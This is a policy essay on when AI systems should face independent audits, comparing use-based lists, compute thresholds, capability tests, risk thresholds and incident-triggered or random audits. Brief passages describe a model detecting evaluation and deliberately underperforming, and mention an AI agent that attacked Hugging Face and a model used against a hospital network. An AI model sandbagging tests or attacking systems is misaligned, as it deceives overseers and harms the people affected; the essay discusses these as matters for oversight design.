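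Suppose a department's answers give a risk score of 58 per cent, which is Level III. If it has earned 80 per cent of the points for precautions, its score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3 per cent, which is Level II. With 79 per cent, it gets no reduction and stays at Level III. A person must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so a single answer about precautions could determine whether a person decides the case.

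Peer review starts at Level II. The department must consult at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV, and publish the review or a plain-language summary. The expert may come from a university, another public body or a contractor. This is less than a full audit, because the department chooses the reviewer and the review happens before the system is in use. Still, even moderate-impact systems get a second opinion, which the EU doesn't require for most systems it calls high-risk.

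The Canadian approach also usefully separates a system that recommends a parking permit from one that recommends deportation. But its points don't measure risk. A score of 60 doesn't mean twice the expected harm of a score of 30, and the department that wants the system provides the answers that determine the score.

Departments must publish their completed assessments, which gives outsiders some idea of compliance. In April 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, but departments had published only about 20 assessments. The gap doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because many of the tools may not have made or supported administrative decisions, and the directive didn't cover older systems at first. As with the New York City employers that published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether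 a department ignored the requirement or was never subject to it.

### Systems with no fixed use

A list of uses works well for a product sold to do one job, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot. The same chatbot can screen job applicants, mark exams and assess benefit claims. These uses are all on the EU's list, but the chatbot's provider may not have designed it for any of them.

The provider can keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category by excluding those uses, but under the European Commission's draft, a line in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements or examples promote an excluded use. A company whose website shows a manager ranking CVs with its chatbot would struggle to argue that it had excluded recruitment.

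This limits the scope for abuse, but it probably won't lead to many chatbots being tested. A provider that accepted all the listed uses would have to set and meet thresholds for each of them. Good results on general benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because Wang and colleagues note that the tasks in them often don't resemble the work people give these models. Most providers will find it cheaper to exclude the listed uses in all their materials. An employer that uses the chatbot for hiring anyway can then be left with the provider's duties.

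Defenders of use triggers can reply that these triggers place the duty on whoever chose the use. That reasoning works well for a software firm that builds a hiring product on a general-purpose model, since the firm knows what it is selling, but it works poorly for a manager who pastes job applications into a chatbot.

### Companies that classify themselves

A provider that classifies its system as high-risk takes on a long list of duties, so it has a financial reason to decide that the system is exempt. Even an honest provider may misclassify its system. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 people at a company with more than 100,000 employees as they classified AI systems with an online tool. The tool presented the Act's rules as a series of questions, with definitions and examples.

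The researchers watched 11 of the participants classify real systems from their own work, such as software that detects fights on train cameras. Several misinterpreted the rules and chose the wrong category. Some answered the question about banned uses incorrectly because they thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Ten of the 11 responded to a follow-up survey, and only half of those ten agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

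The other 67 worked unobserved, and 21 of them, or 31 per cent, reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the product-safety route, where they had to know whether any of about 20 other EU laws required an outside check. Only 9 per cent clicked for an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available as very helpful.

Schnitzer and colleagues didn't report what share of the classifications were correct, or give the same system to several people to see whether they agreed. The study therefore shows that people find the rules difficult, but not how consistently they apply them. It also covers just one industrial company, where questions about product safety come up often. A hiring tool is easier for its vendor to classify, because recruitment is on the list by name. But the participants had more help than many small companies would.

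The participants looked at examples more than at any other kind of help, and the researchers recommended an official catalogue of them. The European Commission published a draft catalogue on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

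A slip in the European Commission's draft examples shows the difficulty. The Commission exempts the CV database as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The database is exempt either way, but a vendor with a less obvious case would need to know which condition it relies on.

The EU has some protection against bad classifications, since a provider that claims the exemption must register the system and keep a record of its reasoning. Regulators can search the database for hiring products and ask to see the documents, which gives them a better starting point than New York City has with an employer that posts nothing. But a provider that decides its product isn't a recruitment tool doesn't have to register it under this rule, so a dishonest vendor would do better to deny that its tool is on the list than to claim an exemption.

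### Harms that nobody has listed

A list can cover only the uses its drafters thought of. Annex III doesn't name tenant screening by private landlords, for example, although a family wrongly refused a home may suffer as much as an applicant wrongly refused a job. The entry on credit scores would cover some tenant-screening tools, but probably not one that ranks tenants by how likely they are to complain.

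The Commission reviews the list every year and can add a use without a new act of Parliament if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the systems already listed. Osborne Clarke's text gives 11 criteria for judging this, including how many people the system could affect, whether they can opt out, whether someone can easily reverse the result, and how much good the system does. The criteria have no weights. To add tenant screening, the Commission would have to compare its risk with the risks of hiring tools and exam-marking software, which nobody has quantified.

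Legislators have to act before the law covers a harm outside the eight areas. The original Act, in force since August 2024, did not specifically ban AI that makes fake intimate images of real people. The European Union added a ban in July 2026, after such "nudification" apps had spread. Although that was quick for European legislation, the people depicted in these images had a long wait of about two years for the ban.

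The new ban also covers systems that the provider didn't intend to produce such images. It applies if a system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and the provider hasn't put adequate safeguards in place. Legislators could write this rule because they knew exactly which output they wanted to prevent.

The high-risk list has no equivalent. Under the European Commission's draft, foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, so it can't make a system high-risk. A provider has to assess the risk of misuse only if its system is already high-risk for another reason. The attack on the hospital would therefore not make the model used in it high-risk, however easy the attack was to foresee. Legislators couldn't fix this simply by adding the use to the list, because the hospital's own security staff might use the same model to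 find the same flaw and repair it.

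## Triggering audits by computing power or capability

A list of uses can't easily cover the attack on the hospital, so several legislatures have written rules that apply to the most capable models regardless of how people use them. They identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth as many.

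Of these laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit. But any legislature that copied it would probably copy its compute threshold too, so it matters whether that threshold covers the right models.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate a model's training compute. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

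training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and well below the American one. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. Certain models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula.

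An auditor can check the answer against the developer's records of its chips. If 20,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they need 26 days to perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the records showed that the chips had worked on the model for 150 days, the developer would need to explain the difference.

The developer can also work out how much computing power it will use before training starts, since it has to reserve the chips and prepare the data. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computing threshold. A regulator could therefore arrange an audit months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

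Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes compute as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. The relationship is closest among models trained with similar methods. Compute is a very weak guide to fairness, so a hiring tool built on a small model could be badly biased without coming near either threshold.

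### From a White House order to three state laws

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report to the government on models above it. The figure was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could define the technical conditions. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The three state laws have no such lower threshold, so they would not cover a small company with a dangerous biology model even if they had no revenue threshold.

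According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when the order came out. The center sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds lawmakers have set. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order.

The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use in state law. California legislators had put it in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, as a narrower law, but SB 53 kept the same threshold. New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition, as did the federal discussion draft of June 2026.

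The laws differ in what they count and in how strictly they apply the line:

| Rule | Line | What counts | Exceptions to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | Computing used to train the model | The Commerce Department could redefine the conditions |
| California SB 53, followed by New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | The original training run, plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | None for individual models |
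| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data | The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models below the line |

These laws count later training, which matters because developers do a great deal of it. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Even so, the 200-billion-parameter model would need another 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations to cross California's threshold, more than four times as many as its original training took.

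In the EU, crossing the computing threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering evidence such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A badly placed threshold therefore does less damage in the EU than in California, where a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the definition however capable it is. But the Commission can only designate a model below the threshold if it knows enough about it.

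### Frontier models below the frontier line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that this gap in the state laws is a practical problem (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

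The figure seems to include later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the LessWrong forum, points to a clarification to that effect from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. So the models are not below the line just because Kaplan left out reinforcement learning.

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained such a model or started to. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year and makes the world's best models, but trains each with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It would have no frontier models, so it would not be a frontier developer. California would not require it to produce a safety framework or report on its models, and Illinois could not require it to hire an auditor.

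Anthropic is probably not in that position, because Kaplan wrote "most" and a company is covered if it has even one larger model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, Anthropic must publish a framework for its larger models and report on each new one. It would not have to do this for a smaller Claude model, even one more capable than a competitor's model above the threshold. An Illinois auditor could leave the smaller model out of the audit, unless Anthropic's framework promised to treat it like the larger ones.

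A company could also aim for 9 × 10²⁵ and rely on better methods to make up the difference. Nobody has shown that any developer has done this. But it would be easier than keeping revenue below $500 million, and customers might not notice.

Signs of the problem appeared before Kaplan's disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, listed DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 by further training its V3 model, which, according to the company, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. R1 would reach even the EU's line only if the further training used about twice that amount. Experts writing for California's governor thus counted R1 as "frontier", although it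 almost certainly falls outside the resulting California law's definition.

A company that trains its models efficiently may still use a lot of computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. If a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, less than 2 per cent of that bill. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers and running experiments. A developer may use a great deal of computing to find a more efficient way to train, but the state laws count only the computing used to train the resulting model.

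This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of choosing companies by their total spending on AI research. A spending test would cover a company that used its money to make training more efficient, but it wouldn't identify which of the company's models an auditor should examine.

### How many models will cross the line

While Kaplan's figures suggest that the American line misses capable models, Epoch AI's projections suggest that it will soon cover too many. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would have crossed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and by 2030. Its median scenario continued existing trends, and the other two were meant as plausible extremes:

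| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's lower computing-power threshold by the end of 2028. Its projections include only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for notability, such as wide use or record performance. Epoch AI counts a model and its further-trained versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one entry. A law that treated each version as a new model would cover more models.

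Overestimates of compute would make such projections too high. Many developers don't publish their training figures, so outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI identified models above 10²⁵ operations by looking for any that scored as well as models known to exceed that threshold. This is sensible when training methods are similar, but it overestimates the compute used by an efficiently trained model. Nesov had guessed, partly from prices and hardware, that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he thought some of them were probably below 10²⁶.

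In Epoch AI's median scenario, the computing used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. If that growth continued but every estimate were three times too high, the threshold would still cover a large number of models, but each projected count would be reached about nine months late. The count could fall much further if better methods led developers to stop enlarging their training runs. Kaplan's disclosure covers only one company, so it isn't enough to show which of these will happen.

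By 2030, the line might therefore cover 200 models, many of them ordinary by then, and still miss an efficient model that was among the best in the world. Raising the line would exclude some of the ordinary models but would also miss more of the efficient ones.

California may instead lower its threshold to 10²⁵ operations. AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would make that change and strengthen SB 53 in other ways, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. A week earlier, critics had objected to a threshold at that level during a debate over federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought it could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

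Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison. Some of the leading models may well be near 10²⁷, but others were below 10²⁶, less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's worry about cost is more reasonable. Under the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A $500,000 audit would add less than 4 per cent to that, but the developer might also need to hire staff to write frameworks and reports. Keeping the revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups but would also keep its existing drawbacks.

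Lawmakers could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models a year will be within a tenth of the largest run by 2030, a number that a small regulator could handle. But developers would need to know their competitors' figures to tell whether the law applied to them. A model could also fall below the threshold because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though the model itself was no less dangerous.

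### Copying a model and giving it longer to think

Developers can also produce a capable model without much training compute by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens from a larger one. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of the EU's threshold. The smaller model usually won't match the larger one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks the developer chose to copy.

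Counting the operations used to generate the text still brings the total to only about 10²⁴. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model would use 8 × 10²³ operations to write those 2 trillion tokens. To cover distilled models, a law would have to count the original model's training as well, but it would then also cover many small, harmless copies. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's legislature originally included distilled models in the RAISE Act and that the 2026 amendments removed them.

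The Center lists other ways to derive a model cheaply from one that already has the capability. One is quantization, in which a developer stores the parameters with less precision so that the model runs on smaller computers. Quantization matters most for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can do it.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and can make several attempts at a problem. Suppose a model finds the flaw in the hospital's network in 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, although the training compute is the same. An attacker with enough money could therefore get much more out of a model than a regulator would expect from its training compute.

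### Measuring what the model can do

The laws use compute as a proxy for capability, and one alternative is to measure capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition of frontier models. The agency would consult the industry, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address, and update it regularly. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, and a capability-based definition could cover an efficient model that falls below the current compute threshold. The developers it consulted would have useful knowledge but also a stake in the definition.

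A dangerous-capability test could then serve as the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, describes one possible test for biological weapons risk. Evaluators ask people without specialist training to safely simulate key steps in an attack. Only some have access to the model, and the evaluators measure how much it improves the success rate.

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, so it would seem to need an audit under a law that set the trigger at 15. But with groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, so another evaluator could easily get a result below the trigger. The law would have to specify the group size, how to treat uncertain results and, harder still, how realistic the simulation must be.

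Many developers already set capability thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and Illinois will require large developers to publish theirs. A legislature could also require an outside audit whenever a model reached one of these thresholds. But if developers still set the thresholds themselves, some would have a reason to set them high.

### What can go wrong with a capability test

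Test results depend heavily on how hard the evaluators try. A model may fail a hacking task with a simple prompt and succeed once someone gives it better tools and several attempts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecast that success rates on a benchmark of software repairs at the start of 2026 would be 54 per cent with little effort and 87 per cent with the best available methods. If those forecasts were right and a law had set its trigger at 70 per cent on that benchmark, a developer could have avoided an audit by putting little effort into the test.

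That makes it unwise to leave the test entirely to the developer. An independent evaluator has less reason to want a low score but needs more than ordinary access to the model. It has to test a version without the usual refusals, since a criminal may find a way around them, and it needs time to build good tools. A government laboratory could run the most sensitive tests, such as those on weapons, where publishing the test materials would be dangerous. It would still depend on the developer for access and need enough staff to keep up with new models.

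A model might also detect that it is being tested, because test problems are often neater than real requests or resemble published benchmarks. It could then deliberately underperform, and evaluators would underestimate the danger. Evaluators can disguise the test as ordinary work, or give the model a little training on the task and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast, but neither method is conclusive. By contrast, behaving differently in a test would not lower the count of operations in the developer's records.

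The other big difference is timing. Nobody can test a finished model until training ends, and by then someone could already steal its parameters and the developer's staff might be using it. Developers can test partly trained versions, but a model may acquire a dangerous skill late in reinforcement learning. If the law required an audit before release, a late test result could also leave only a few weeks for the audit. An auditor who knew the planned compute could start reading the developer's security plans before training began.

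Some AI companies have proposed other measurements that are available earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use "pretraining loss" to help set common limits on how fast they advance. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. In an article replying to Pachocki, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would need to offset.

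The loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a hospital. Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements. Both men were discussing when developers should slow down, but an audit trigger based on loss would have the same problem. Training compute does include reinforcement learning, but the total doesn't show whether the developer taught the model to hack or to write poetry.

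### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism, because they use compute only to decide which models require testing, not to identify which ones are dangerous. Without some rule of this kind, a regulator would have to test every model, including thousands of small ones that nobody has reason to worry about.

Suppose 60 models cross a fairly low threshold, a screening test costs $200,000, and a full audit costs $3 million. Auditing all 60 would cost $180 million. If screening found dangerous capabilities in eight of them, screening all 60 and auditing those eight would cost $36 million. With costs like these, which are invented for illustration, a threshold that is too low for a compulsory audit may be reasonable for a compulsory test. Sacks's objection to the 10²⁵ threshold would also be weaker if a small developer that crossed it and passed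 the test faced no further requirements.

The EU has something close to this arrangement. Developers whose models exceed its threshold must assess them for systemic risks, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the code concentrates on four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions.

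The company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To use this exemption, the company must know the earlier model well, find that the new one scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no other reason to think the new one is more dangerous. The company is also exempt if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

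Under the code, compute determines whether a model is covered, and a comparison of capabilities helps determine whether outsiders must test it. This avoids paying for the same evaluation after every small improvement, but the developer still makes the first judgment about whether its new model is safer. A company in a hurry to release could convince itself too easily, and the exception for when no evaluators are available could become routine if few people are qualified. An outside evaluation is also narrower than an audit of the whole developer, since evaluators may learn what a model can do but not whether anyone could steal it.

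A first filter still has to cover the models that matter. DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below both thresholds, so the law would not have required a screening test. The EU can designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk, and an independent scientific panel can alert its AI Office to one that seems to do so. American states could add a similar power, or require a test of any model that scored above a certain level on public benchmarks, whatever its compute. Benchmark scores are crude evidence of danger, but they would be good enough to justify a test.

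Bommasani and colleagues gave California similar advice. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and told lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a measure. They considered compute the most attractive measure of a model's development cost but thought that most policies should combine it with other measures. Test results and the model's effects would be closer to what lawmakers care about but are harder to measure. A requirement to publish basic information could therefore use a simple compute threshold, while a requirement to undergo an expensive audit could also depend on test results or the number of people using the model.

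They also advised lawmakers to prepare both to adjust the level of a measure and to replace the measure when it stops working. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds without a new act of Parliament as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, but only the legislature can change them. AB 1 would lower the number but keep the measure, so it would also cover models that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but only until developers learned to match those models with fewer operations. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months when Kaplan disclosed how many of Anthropic's models were below its threshold.

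## How high to set the line, and what an audit must achieve to justify it

In economic terms, an audit is worth requiring if the harm it prevents would cost more than the audit. If an audit costs $2 million and prevents 20 per cent of a company's expected loss, including harm to outsiders, it breaks even at an expected loss of $10 million a year. A company with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage is exactly at that threshold.

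The result depends on whom the law audits. In the example of the 200 employers, each one's hiring tool causes an expected loss of $10,000 a year. An audit that prevented 20 per cent of this would save $2,000, which is probably less than any auditor would charge. Together, the 200 employers' expected losses are $2 million a year, so one equally effective audit of the product they share would save $400,000. That audit might be less effective, because an auditor at the vendor can't see where each employer sets its pass mark.

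The main difficulty with rare disasters is that nobody knows their probability. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of the $1 billion harm anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 million, and the audit prevents $200,000 of it, for a net loss of $1.8 million. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million, and the audit prevents $10 million of it, for a net gain of $8 million.

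A regulator can sometimes decide without narrowing the range of risk estimates. If the risk could only be 0.1 or 5 per cent, the audit would be worth requiring as long as the higher figure had at least an 18 per cent chance of being right. That chance is enough because skipping a needed audit would be a more expensive mistake than requiring an unnecessary one. But experts who disagree about the risk may also disagree about whether the higher figure is that likely.

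### Auditing too many companies or missing one

Any trigger based on a proxy will include some safe companies and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose a low line covers 40 companies, five of them risky, and a high line covers only six, four of them risky. Each risky company has an expected loss of $50 million and each of the others $1 million. An audit still costs $2 million and prevents 20 per cent of the loss. These figures are invented:

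| | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Companies audited | 40 | 6 |
| Cost of the audits | $80m | $12m |
| Harm prevented at risky companies | $50m | $40m |
| Harm prevented at other companies | $7m | $0.4m |
| Net result | −$23m | +$28.4m |

The low line catches one more risky company, but the 34 extra audits cost $68 million and prevent only $16.6 million of harm.

If the company that the high line misses has an expected loss of $500 million instead of $50 million, auditing it prevents $100 million of harm, and the low line gains $67 million. The high line still gains $28.4 million because it doesn't cover that company. The low line is better once the missed company's expected loss exceeds about $307 million, equivalent to a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster.

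Rare, very large harms are a reason to set the line lower, because a needless audit wastes at most $2 million, while the damage from a dangerous company that goes unaudited has no such limit. The company's record is also unlikely to reveal the danger, since a company with a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of disaster has a 97 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

Anyone could use this argument to justify auditing any company by imagining a large enough disaster. It also assumes that audits prevent 20 per cent of the worst losses, although auditors have the least experience with disasters that have never happened. If audits prevented only 10 per cent, the low line would lose $6.5 million even with the $500 million company included, while the high line would gain $8.2 million. The low line does better than the high line only if audits prevent more than about 13 per cent.

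*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that the line covers by mistake. It also warns that a low line may create more demand than auditors can meet, which encourages them to produce many poor audits. The 20 per cent in the example might therefore be too high for the low line even if it were right for the high one. Some small start-ups might also decide not to launch a product, and the $2 million does not include that loss.

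### Risk thresholds

A legislature could drop the proxies and set the line at a level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

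These thresholds set how much risk society will tolerate, whereas the $10 million line marks the point at which an audit is good value. A company well within the tolerable limit could still be worth auditing. One far above the limit would need to reduce its risk, not just hire an auditor.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on those for decisions such as whether to release a model. For example, suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model enables a $1 billion attack on hospitals. If 200 criminals a year try to use the model for this and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, two get through. The capability threshold is then the point at which the model would give each of those two a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

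To do the calculation, the company must state its assumptions, which outsiders can then dispute. But the result depends heavily on those assumptions. With 2,000 criminals instead of 200, the capability threshold would be 1 in 20,000. Such low rates are also hard to test for. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model's success rate is below 1 in 2,000, evaluators would need about 6,000 independent attempts with no successes.

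One argument for starting with the acceptable risk is that a company that has already built a model will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues recognise that a fixed threshold also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. A developer that assumed 100 criminals instead of 200 could release a model twice as capable of helping each one. Partly for this reason, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

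At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but could define them by a model's capabilities instead of estimates of risk. No AI company seems to have adopted a numerical risk threshold since. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain one. The Illinois law gives figures for severity, such as $1 billion in property damage, but none for likelihood.

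Poor estimates are probably the main reason. Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" in 2024. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to escape human control. She also wrote that AI companies' claims about this risk were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count, the way an auditor can count a hiring tool's mistakes.

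### Alternatives to a single line

Legislators could choose an option between a full audit and nothing. Under the "baseline plus" approach that NTIA described, a law could require a short outside review of all 40 companies in the example, at $100,000 each, and then a full audit of only those with worrying results. If the reviews flagged nine companies, including all five risky ones, the total cost would be $22 million. The net gain would be $28.8 million in the ordinary case and $118.8 million if one company had the $500 million expected loss.

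This depends on the short review finding the right companies. If it flagged eight companies but missed the most dangerous one, the net gain would be $20.8 million, less than with the high line alone. The regulator would also have $4 million less to spend on audits and might be falsely reassured.

A law could instead keep the high line and audit other companies after a serious incident. Only one of the 34 companies below the high line is risky, so one picked at random has about a 3 per cent chance of being the risky one. Suppose the risky company has a serious near miss in half of all years, and each of the others in 5 per cent. A company that reports a near miss then has about a 23 per cent chance of being the risky one, which makes an audit much better value.

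In 2026, METR conducted an outside investigation of this kind after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its report in August. Cotra considers the report a fairly good example of sharing evidence, although METR withheld the prompts and code behind its analysis.

Incident triggers can fail because a disaster may come without an earlier near miss. They also give companies a reason to hide incidents, because reporting one brings an audit. A law could reduce that incentive by making the penalty for hiding an incident much worse than an audit, and by protecting employees who report incidents themselves.

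Random audits don't depend on a company reporting anything. If a regulator picked four of the 34 companies at random, it would have a 12 per cent chance of choosing the risky one. In the ordinary case, the four audits would cost $8 million and prevent about $2 million of harm on average. They would be worthwhile if the possibility of an audit led all 34 companies to reduce their expected losses by about 7 per cent, but nobody has measured whether it would.

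Leaving out any such deterrence, the designs compare as follows. The last column assumes that the company missed by the high line has an expected loss of $500 million:

| Design | Expected number of full audits | Net gain, ordinary case | Net gain, one very dangerous company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low line | 40 | −$23m | $67m |
| High line | 6 | $28.4m | $28.4m |
| High line plus audits after near misses | About 8 | $29.4m | $74.4m |
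| High line plus four random audits | 10 | $22.4m | $32.9m |
| Short review of all 40, then audits | 9 | $28.8m | $118.8m |

Random audits look poor in the table, but it omits their use in estimating how often the regulator's line is wrong. New York City's regulator couldn't tell whether an employer that published no audit was breaking the law. If it checked 100 of these employers at random and found that 30 used tools the law covered, the true share would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent. This would take 100 enquiries about software and no full audits.

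Brundage and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They recommend periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and additional reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as how a model responds to users. An auditor's approval would lapse if the facts behind it changed, so a developer could not use a January audit to defend a model it had substantially altered in March.

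### What audits cost and who can do them

The $2 million figure is plausible for a fairly thorough audit of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A broader one would cost $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialist verification could cost several million dollars a year. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, so they know the costs but also stand to gain from demand for them.

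The supply of qualified people may matter more than the price of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI in early 2026. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

METR's study of Anthropic later that year gives some idea of how much work a deep investigation takes. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it dealt with one main question. If a full audit covered ten questions in the same depth, the low line's 40 audits would need more than 200 people a year and the high line's six would need just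 over 30. The field could manage the high line now, but the low line would take up a large part of its workforce.

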